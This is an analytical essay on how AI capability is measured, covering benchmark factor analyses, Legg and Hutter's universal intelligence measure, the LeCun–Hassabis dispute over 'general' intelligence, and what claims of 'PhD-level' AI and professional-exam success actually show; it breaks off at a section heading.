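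Adding people to such a scale is harder to defend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places models and groups of people on a common line, though it calls this "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single ranking of tests by difficulty fits both groups. A version with four separate axes is meant to address this.

Another problem is that models released several years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample covering a long period will show high correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. Krakauer estimated the size of this effect using 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, and still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the general rise in scores over time.

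The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. He concludes that developers had begun to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools. But there were only seven models in each period, and a standard check for further factors did not confirm a second factor in either period.

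Krakauer also found that once he removed the first component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he takes this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But the arithmetic of removing the component could produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. When five tests have nearly equal weight in the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a surplus on one test requires a deficit on another. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts on each test, their average correlation will be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

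There may still be a real second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one, of borderline significance, that separates models good at acting on a computer from models good at vision and mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which were in the first group.

### Intelligence, achievement or scale?

A shared factor justifies ranking models with one number. Researchers disagree about what the number measures.

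One possible explanation is model size. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and much slower after that. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But size and intelligence are not really rival explanations, because making a model larger could be one way of making it more intelligent, just as brain structure could be one cause of differences in intelligence between people.

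The more serious alternative is achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill. When IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its makers had designed it for that kind of question. He proposed that experts in human intelligence write new tests, which the machine would have to take without further programming. Language models are built for more than one quiz, but they train on so much text that a benchmark question may closely resemble something they have already processed. Gignac and Szodorai therefore argue that there is better evidence for "artificial achievement" than for artificial intelligence.

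Ilić and Gignac left the question open and called their factor "artificial general ability". Their data could not have settled it, because none of the 12 tests was a good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the one that loaded most strongly on the factor was a set of mathematics questions, where teaching helps a great deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes more modestly from its single factor that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and that developers need different ones. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results partly to test collections that omit relevant aspects of intelligence.

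Intelligence, achievement and scale would each make scores rise together, so more correlations between the same benchmarks will not show which is responsible. A tester would need problems that the model's training had not prepared it for, which is the idea behind tests of learning efficiency.

### Success in every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures one agent at a time, so the result does not depend on how others perform. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. The reward can depend on winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else.

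In their example, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the player does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The formula, in the form that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use, is:

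Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

- **π** is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, and **Σ<sub>μ</sub>** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **V<sub>μ</sub>(π)** is the reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Rewards in the distant future count for less.
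- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen reference computer.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose that there are only two environments, both versions of the coin game. In "Heads", both coins always land heads, and the shortest program that describes the environment is 2 bits long. In "Fair", the coins are fair, and the shortest program is 3 bits long. One agent, Stubborn, always guesses one head. The other, Learner, experiments and then follows whatever has worked, so it loses a little at the start in Heads and wastes some guesses in Fair. The figures are invented.

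| Agent | Reward in Heads (weight 1/4) | Reward in Fair (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.0625 = 0.0625 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.275 |

Learner gets the higher score, although Stubborn is better at the fair game. Because the sum includes every computable environment, an agent can score well only by working out which environment it is in and adapting. The measure doesn't require a human comparison group, so it could apply to a dog or to a machine unlike any animal.

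One objection is that the weights favour simple environments too heavily. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer counts about a millionth as much, so a simulated hospital adds almost nothing to the score compared with a coin game. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and applying it to which successes matter requires a further argument. A defender could say that an agent in an unknown environment has to begin with some expectations, and that simple ones are a reasonable start. That is sensible advice for the agent, but a hospital looking for a machine to run its wards would not weight its tests by simplicity.

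In practice, nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, because no procedure can work out K for every environment.

### The choice of reference computer

Leike and Hutter raise a more fundamental objection, and Hutter is one of the measure's inventors. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose a second reference computer has a built-in instruction for tossing fair coins, so that Fair takes 1 bit and Heads takes 6. The weights become 1/2 and 1/64. Stubborn now scores 0.25 and Learner about 0.214, so the ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

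Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference computer that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. The choice of reference computer can also ruin the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference computer. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other would lead to full reward for ever. They then choose a reference computer that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

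Mathematicians in this field usually argue that the choice of reference computer hardly matters. A program written for one computer can run on another through a translator, so K changes by no more than the translator's length. For a system that only predicts a sequence, this limits the number of extra mistakes. It doesn't limit an agent's mistakes in the same way, because what an agent learns depends on what it tries. An agent whose initial weights favour environments where any change of habit is disastrous may never experiment, and so never find out that the danger was imaginary.

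Theorists could agree to use only "natural" computers. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to define these by the lengths of the translators between machines, but his procedure turned out to have no solution. Theorists could also allow only computers with short translators to and from a trusted one. This would exclude the strangest cases, but somebody would still have to choose the trusted computer.

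If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would rank higher however the environments were weighted. Leike and Hutter showed that this never happens across all computable environments, so the ranking always depends on the weights. For any agent, there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rival.

The measure is therefore relative to the choice of reference computer. If researchers fix that computer before they see any results, the comparison is definite and nobody can rig it afterwards. Any benchmark with a published scoring rule is in roughly the same position. A relative score isn't universal, but it can still be useful if the people who rely on it accept the weights.

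### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which are about methods of searching for the best solution to a problem. They proved that all such methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, which gives eight possible sequences. One forecaster predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite. Whatever the first two days were, two sequences remain possible, one with a wet third day and one with a dry one. Each forecaster is therefore right in four of the eight sequences, and no other method can do better.

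*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses the theorems to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every task. It also argues that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a persuasive objection to the idea of a machine that excels at everything computable.

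The argument from these theorems has little force against more modest aims. The theorems average over problems that mostly have no pattern at all, but real weather has many patterns. One forecaster can therefore be better than another everywhere people need forecasts without contradicting the theorems. Legg and Hutter's measure also falls outside the theorems, because it weights problems unequally and the theorems assume equal weights.

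The theorems also do not show that a specialist will always beat a generalist. Tasks often share structure, and practice at one can improve another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but point out that training on several tasks can also hurt performance when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger in a given case. Their best example of specialisation is AlphaFold, which set a new standard for predicting protein shapes because its designers built it for that purpose.

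### LeCun and Hassabis

Before the podcast, LeCun had objected to the term "AGI" in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. He said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that his group at Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". He repeated the argument in stronger words on the podcast, and Hassabis answered publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

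According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments. Hassabis also argued that the human brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Musk agreed with Hassabis. LeCun then narrowed his complaint, and Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* quotes him as objecting to the use of "general" to mean "human level".

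Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are always limited. Even if brains are equivalent to Turing machines in principle, which they think is far from obvious, a real person can deal with only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. An ordinary desktop computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, even before anyone installed useful software on it. If this ability were enough for general intelligence, engineers would have achieved it decades ago. Hassabis's argument therefore has to rest on the word "learn", and on people learning new things within a lifetime, which brings back the limits he set aside.

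LeCun's side also has a weak argument. The paper argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is not good at chess, since ordinary programs easily beat him. This is about his level of skill, not the range of things he can do. Carlsen can also cook and hold a conversation, which a chess program cannot do. Even if a different specialist beat him at each task, that would not make him a specialist. To show that people's abilities are narrow, LeCun needs tasks that people cannot do at all. There must be a vast number of these among all possible tasks, but most would interest nobody.

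LeCun is right if "general" means able to learn any conceivable task with realistic resources, since no person can do that. Hassabis may be right if it means able to learn any computable task with unlimited resources. Most claims that AGI has arrived don't require either ability. They require a machine that can do the tasks people can do, at some stated level, whether those tasks are a large or tiny part of everything possible.

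### Adaptable instead of general

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They do not expect one model to do everything, and think that folding proteins and folding laundry, for example, should be done by different AIs.

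Goldfeder and colleagues prefer this goal because they think existing definitions of AGI either require the impossible, call something general that is not, or provide no way to measure progress. They fault OpenAI's charter twice, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks and because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. The first objection is mostly to the name, since the charter's test would be the same if OpenAI called the result something else. They answer that names matter when they describe the aim of a whole field, and that thinking of human intelligence as general encourages researchers merely to imitate it.

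Their proposal avoids the common mistake of requiring a system to have every skill from the start, so a system does not automatically fail because it hasn't been trained on a task. It also gives developers a reason to build AI for work that no person can do. But the proposal still requires breadth, even though it drops the word "general". "Any task humans can do" is as broad as the most demanding definitions of AGI, and exceeding people at all of those tasks is a higher standard than matching them.

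Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open the older problem of how to decide which tasks are "useful", whether by economic value, social agreement or something else. Measuring how fast a system learns does not solve this problem, because that speed depends on which tasks the system has to learn and what it already knew, and the proposal specifies neither.

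## What does it mean to call a machine "PhD-level"?

Goldfeder and colleagues left open which tasks a capable machine should be able to do. The label "PhD-level" doesn't settle this either, because people with PhDs can do several different things. They can answer hard questions about a narrow field, read the latest work in it, and carry out research that somebody else has planned. They have also spent several years on research of their own, ending in a thesis that added something new to the field. A machine might match them in one of these ways and not in the others, and the companies that call their systems "PhD-level" rarely say which they mean.

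### From toddler to doctorate

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. She compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to a toddler and its successor GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in about a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. The school's own account, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), includes the same restriction to specific tasks.

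Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It had scored higher than people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cautioned that this meant only that o1 was better at some of the problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD holder "in all respects".

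The claims became bolder in 2025. In July Musk introduced Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, as "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) reported that he limited this to academic questions and admitted that Grok might lack common sense and had not yet discovered new physics. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that he also claimed it could get perfect SAT scores and near-perfect GRE scores. American universities use the SAT to select undergraduates and the GRE to select graduate students, so people normally take both before they start a doctorate.

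A month later, when presenting GPT-5, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert in anything" (quoted in Marcus, *GPT-5*, 2025). He had dropped Murati's qualification that the claim applied to "specific tasks". GPT-3 had been compared to a toddler 14 months earlier, and the model had not changed since. Nobody had measured these levels. They were impressions, as Altman came close to admitting in a milder version of the claim, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, that the new model "really feels like" talking to an expert.

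Users soon found mistakes that no such expert would make. GPT-5 produced a hopeless map of North America and, according to Marcus, still broke the rules of chess. Some defenders replied that an older model was drawing the pictures. In September Hassabis called the talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense. He accepted that the systems had some abilities at that level, but said that they weren't capable in general and could get high-school mathematics or simple counting wrong if a question was worded in a certain way. Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, notes that Hassabis was criticising a competitor and that his own company's models had similar problems. His objection is still good, because comparing a system with a PhD student wrongly implies that it is capable in general.

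### Why the ladder works for people

School levels are informative about people because of a pattern the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. In a Guttman scale, tasks run from easy to hard, and anyone who passes a hard task also passes all the easier ones. The hardest task someone passes therefore shows how they would do on the rest.

A person with a PhD in chemistry can nearly always count, do school algebra and pass an undergraduate exam. This is partly because advanced skills build on basic ones, and partly because universities rarely admit people to a doctorate unless they have passed the earlier stages. Neither reason applies fully to a machine, which may learn to answer graduate-level questions without becoming reliable at counting.

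The table below is a simplified illustration, based on Hassabis's complaint.

| Task | School leaver | Graduate | PhD holder | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects reliably | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| School mathematics | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Undergraduate science exam | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Graduate-level science questions | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Four tasks allow 16 combinations of passes and failures, but only five fit a Guttman scale: passing none, the easiest one, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four. The machine's results match none of these five. It is at PhD level if judged by the hardest task it passes, but below a school leaver if judged by the easiest task it fails. It passes three tasks, as many as the graduate, but the graduate can count and cannot answer the graduate-level questions. No single level describes the machine,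 and combining its abilities into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each.

The failures also change from model to model. In 2024, Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* praised o1 for correctly answering that 9.9 is more than 9.11 and that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters, the sort of question that other models got wrong. A criticism based on one such mistake may therefore not apply to models released a year later.

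The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect such unevenness to last. They argue that AI will often combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, and that any ranking of AI and humans on a single scale would be arbitrary. On their view, a system can make an obvious blunder and still have outstanding general intelligence, just as people can be intelligent without being able to work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. An excellent test result also doesn't show that the system can do anything beyond that kind of test.

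The bad map shows why "PhD-level" is misleading as a general description, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's cautious claim about o1. Someone who uses a "PhD-level" machine has to check whether it can count, which an employer doesn't have to do when hiring a physicist with a doctorate.

### Answering exam questions

The most direct evidence for the phrase "PhD-level" comes from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues created. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one scored 65%, or 74% when discounting clear mistakes they identified afterwards.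 *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives these figures.

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Those experts' scores on the subset would be an inflated human baseline, because their answers helped decide which questions went in. OpenAI therefore recruited new experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, compared with 78% for o1, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

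On a single attempt, o1 scored 93% in physics but only 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores in each subject, we cannot tell whether it beat the chemists at chemistry.

That doubt is now out of date. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 were less than one percentage point behind. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because it is saturated, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* agrees that it is.

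If "PhD-level" means answering difficult exam questions as well as specialists do, the best current systems easily qualify. Unlike any PhD holder, they do this in all three sciences. Even highly skilled people scored only 34% on such questions outside their own field.

Altman's claim of PhD-level expertise in "anything" was still premature in 2025. GPT-5 scored at most 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader set of academic questions, and Grok 4 reportedly scored 44%, according to the University of Edinburgh's article. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the benchmark's own paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), connects high scores with expert performance on closed-ended questions, where somebody already knows the answer.

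Epoch AI describes the old approach to benchmarks as using text-only questions that are easy to grade, take little time and favour human experts. By contrast, a doctorate takes years, and its results are often hard to judge. Good exam results are similarly a poor guide to professional work, because clients and patients rarely present their problems as multiple-choice questions.

### Following current research

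In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued that the phrase should refer to being able to discuss current research, rather than knowing facts that anyone can look up. As a test, he proposed "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". Many doctoral programmes already test this by giving students a list of papers and then holding an oral exam on them.

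Fortnow gave GPT-5 two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not. He asked it questions about the papers, ending with one about new research directions. He found its answers more technical than he would have liked but thought it would probably have passed the oral exam.

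This was an informal trial in one field, and Fortnow was both examiner and judge. One reader pointed out that the newer paper cited the older one, so a language model should be able to deal with the apparent contradiction. Another reader made a more serious objection, that an oral exam works for people because they can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. A language model can store far more text than any student, so the same answers are weaker evidence that it has understood the papers.

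There were also clear failures at the time. Marcus quotes the psychologist Jonathan Shedler, who had found serious errors in Grok's description of one of his papers. According to the paper, psychodynamic therapy worked at least as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, but Grok reported the opposite. Grok also gave the main study's effect size as 0.33, a number that appears nowhere in the paper, when the correct figure was 0.97.

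Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues provide better evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They asked AI agents to write two research papers and had specialists judge them. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs and searching the web, over many steps. The way the agents reviewed the literature impressed both specialists, and the agents proposed ideas similar to those the specialists had started with. AI reviewers also found many of the flaws that the specialists found in the finished papers.

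However, the AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work. One cited 16 sources where the human researchers had cited 52, and the other cited 36 where they had cited 69. Current systems probably meet Fortnow's definition for a well-presented paper, at least in computing. They are less good at recognising which parts of a paper matter most, which an examiner would expect a doctoral student to know.

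### Carrying out set research tasks

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had announced the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This claim is more useful than "PhD-level" because it specifies the kind of task, the supervision and roughly how long the work would take a person.

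Some of the evidence only shows how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. Agents could run that long and still produce little of value, and OpenAI accepts that such figures are hard to interpret.

A more relevant measure is how often the agents succeeded. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes of tasks its researchers had set, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

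That does not necessarily defeat the claim, since human interns need help too. Reminding an intern where to find a file and solving the hard part for him would both count as interventions, but only the second suggests that he can't do the job. The four-to-eight-hour figure also covers at most one normal working day, while the definition includes tasks lasting several days. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the success rates look better if those tasks were the hardest. It also chose the goal, measured the results and announced the success itself, so outside researchers would need to repeat the test before the claim could be considered established.

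Kirgis and colleagues provide some independent support. Their agents debugged rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed people only for logistical help, such as repairing a fault in the harness. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The two sources suggest that current systems can do much of the technical work of a junior AI researcher under supervision. Neither source tested work at a laboratory bench, where many PhD students spend most of their time.

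### Producing original work

Universities award PhDs for original research, so the ability to do such research is the most demanding meaning of "PhD-level" and arguably the most natural one. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist quoted on the data-visualisation blog FlowingData, says that a doctorate requires tenacity more than exceptional intelligence. He assumes that AI has enough tenacity as long as somebody pays for the computing, but thinks it cannot reason, reflect on its own thinking, or keep improving an accurate picture of its subject. He says it struggles most at the edge of human knowledge, with situations that few people have encountered or written about.

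Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that comes close to this, which they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

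Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to follow. One agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no working signal existed.

The agents also lacked the tenacity that Wilke had credited them with. One had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Their own automatic reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, and they usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both papers also broke a simple instruction by running onto a tenth page when the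 limit was nine.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It also didn't give PhD students the same six days, in which most would probably fail too. But lack of time doesn't explain the agents' early decisions or unspent money. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. The result applies to systems from the middle of 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

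Mathematics provides much stronger evidence for the claim. In February 2026, leading mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished research. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its answers were hard to verify without expert review. The company first claimed six solutions but later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

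In May another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to disprove it himself, said he was impressed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Few doctoral theses solve problems that experts have failed to solve for so long.

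On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised another 14. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

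Specialists disagreed about the manuscripts' value. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Just one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt called some of the manuscripts AI garbage, while Michael Douglas thought their release had begun a new era for mathematics.

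A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the solution's Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

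The originality of that work is also in dispute. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. In late October OpenAI claimed a further result, on the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. The result adds little to the evidence until others can read the proof.

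The number of failures is also unclear. OpenAI said each of its ten earlier results cost under $2,000, but as the software developer Willison (2026) noted, it did not say how many problems it had paid to work on without finding a solution. Sutherland wants the company to publish its unsuccessful attempts from October too, reportedly thousands of them. A single correct proof shows that a machine can produce original mathematics, but estimating how often it would succeed on a problem chosen by a supervisor requires data on its failures as well.

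The mathematics results and the shadow evaluation are compatible. They involved different models, and a mathematical problem usually has an exact standard for what counts as a solution, so a model can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass a check. Kirgis's agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and no program could check whether they had chosen well.

In mathematics, then, at least one unreleased system has produced original results that are harder than a doctorate requires, even if many of the October manuscripts turn out to be wrong. The agents that attempted open-ended AI research did not reach the standard of a good conference paper. A PhD student also has to explain and defend a thesis, and some of the October manuscripts would be weak by that standard. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of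 his favourite problems.

### Interns and Nobel laureates

Job titles and prizes raise the same difficulty as degrees. OpenAI compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in August 2025 and announced an automated intern 13 months later. For a person, going from expert to intern would be a demotion. The order makes sense only because Altman's PhD comparison was about how well a model answers questions, while the intern claim is about completing tasks.

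Even for people, "intern" isn't clearly a lower level than "PhD". At a 2026 conference, The Information found young AI PhDs queuing to speak to recruiters from OpenAI, where human internships were likely to become scarce. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But companies also take on interns to train them and decide whom to hire, so a model could be better at most tasks without replacing an intern.

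"Nobel-level" is even harder to interpret, because a Nobel Prize in science rewards a particular discovery and involves no exam. The phrase could mean that a machine knows as much as a laureate, reasons as well as one, or has made a discovery that deserves the prize. Amodei's comparison with a Nobel Prize winner, in his definition of powerful AI, is clearer because it comes with examples, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, though most physics laureates could do neither.

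## Does passing a professional exam show that a machine can do the job?

A professional exam seems a firmer basis for comparison than a school level, because passing one is part of qualifying for a particular job. GPT-5 correctly answered 136 of 150 multiple-choice questions (90.7%) in a test modelled on the American certification exam for medical physicists, who work on radiation treatment. People usually need about 70 to 75% to pass the first part of the real exam. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) suggests from this result that the model can operate "at or above the level expected of entry-level board-eligible clinical physicists".

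The exam involved no work in a clinic, so this conclusion depends on the further assumption that whoever scores well will also do the job well.

### Why exam scores are informative about people

Employers also assume that people who pass a professional exam can do the job, and researchers can check this by measuring the correlation, r, between candidates' exam scores and their later job performance. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If the relation between exam scores and job performance is roughly a straight line, then for a candidate who scores z standard deviations above the average on the exam, the best estimate of later performance is r × z standard deviations above the average.

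With invented figures of z = 2 and r = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 2, or one standard deviation above the average. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the candidate beat about 98% of people in the exam but will probably beat only about 84% of them at work. The estimate is lower than the exam score because part of a very high score comes from luck, exam technique and other things that don't help at work. The estimate is also only an average, and about one in eight candidates with this score would turn out worse than the average practitioner.

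Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 hospital patients in Pennsylvania and their 1,744 doctors' scores on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After allowing for differences such as the patient's age and illness, each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital. About 2.7% of the patients died. For a doctor who scored two standard deviations above the average, the figure would be about 2.4%, or three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the researchers work for the board that holds the exam's data and has an interest in showing that the exam is useful.

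Other studies had similar results, though the result depends on how researchers measure practice. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, examined nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. A certification score in the top quarter was associated with an 8% reduction in deaths within seven days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths*, while supervisors' ratings of the same doctors were not associated with patient outcomes. *Pediatric residency milestone performance is not predicted by the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, a study of 188 trainee paediatricians, used supervisors' ratings to measure practice. Their correlation with exam scores was −0.1 in the first year and 0.25 in the third, and neither was statistically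 significant. Given Gray's result, however, the ratings may be a weaker measure than the exam.

None of these figures applies to a machine, because a correlation depends on the group of people it was measured in. Everyone in these studies had been through medical school and worked on hospital wards. Someone who can describe a heart attack in an exam has usually also seen patients having one, so although the exam tests only a small part of what they learned, a good score suggests they learned the rest. A language model learned its answers mainly from text, so there is no similar reason to expect it to have the skills the exam doesn't test.

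Someone who had stolen the answer key could also score two standard deviations above the average. Nobody would predict from that score that they would be a good doctor, even if r among honest candidates were 0.5. The same problem can arise with a language model that hasn't cheated. The formula only works for candidates who resemble the people in the original study, so r would have to be measured separately for machines. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work for language models as they do for people.

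### What a licence adds

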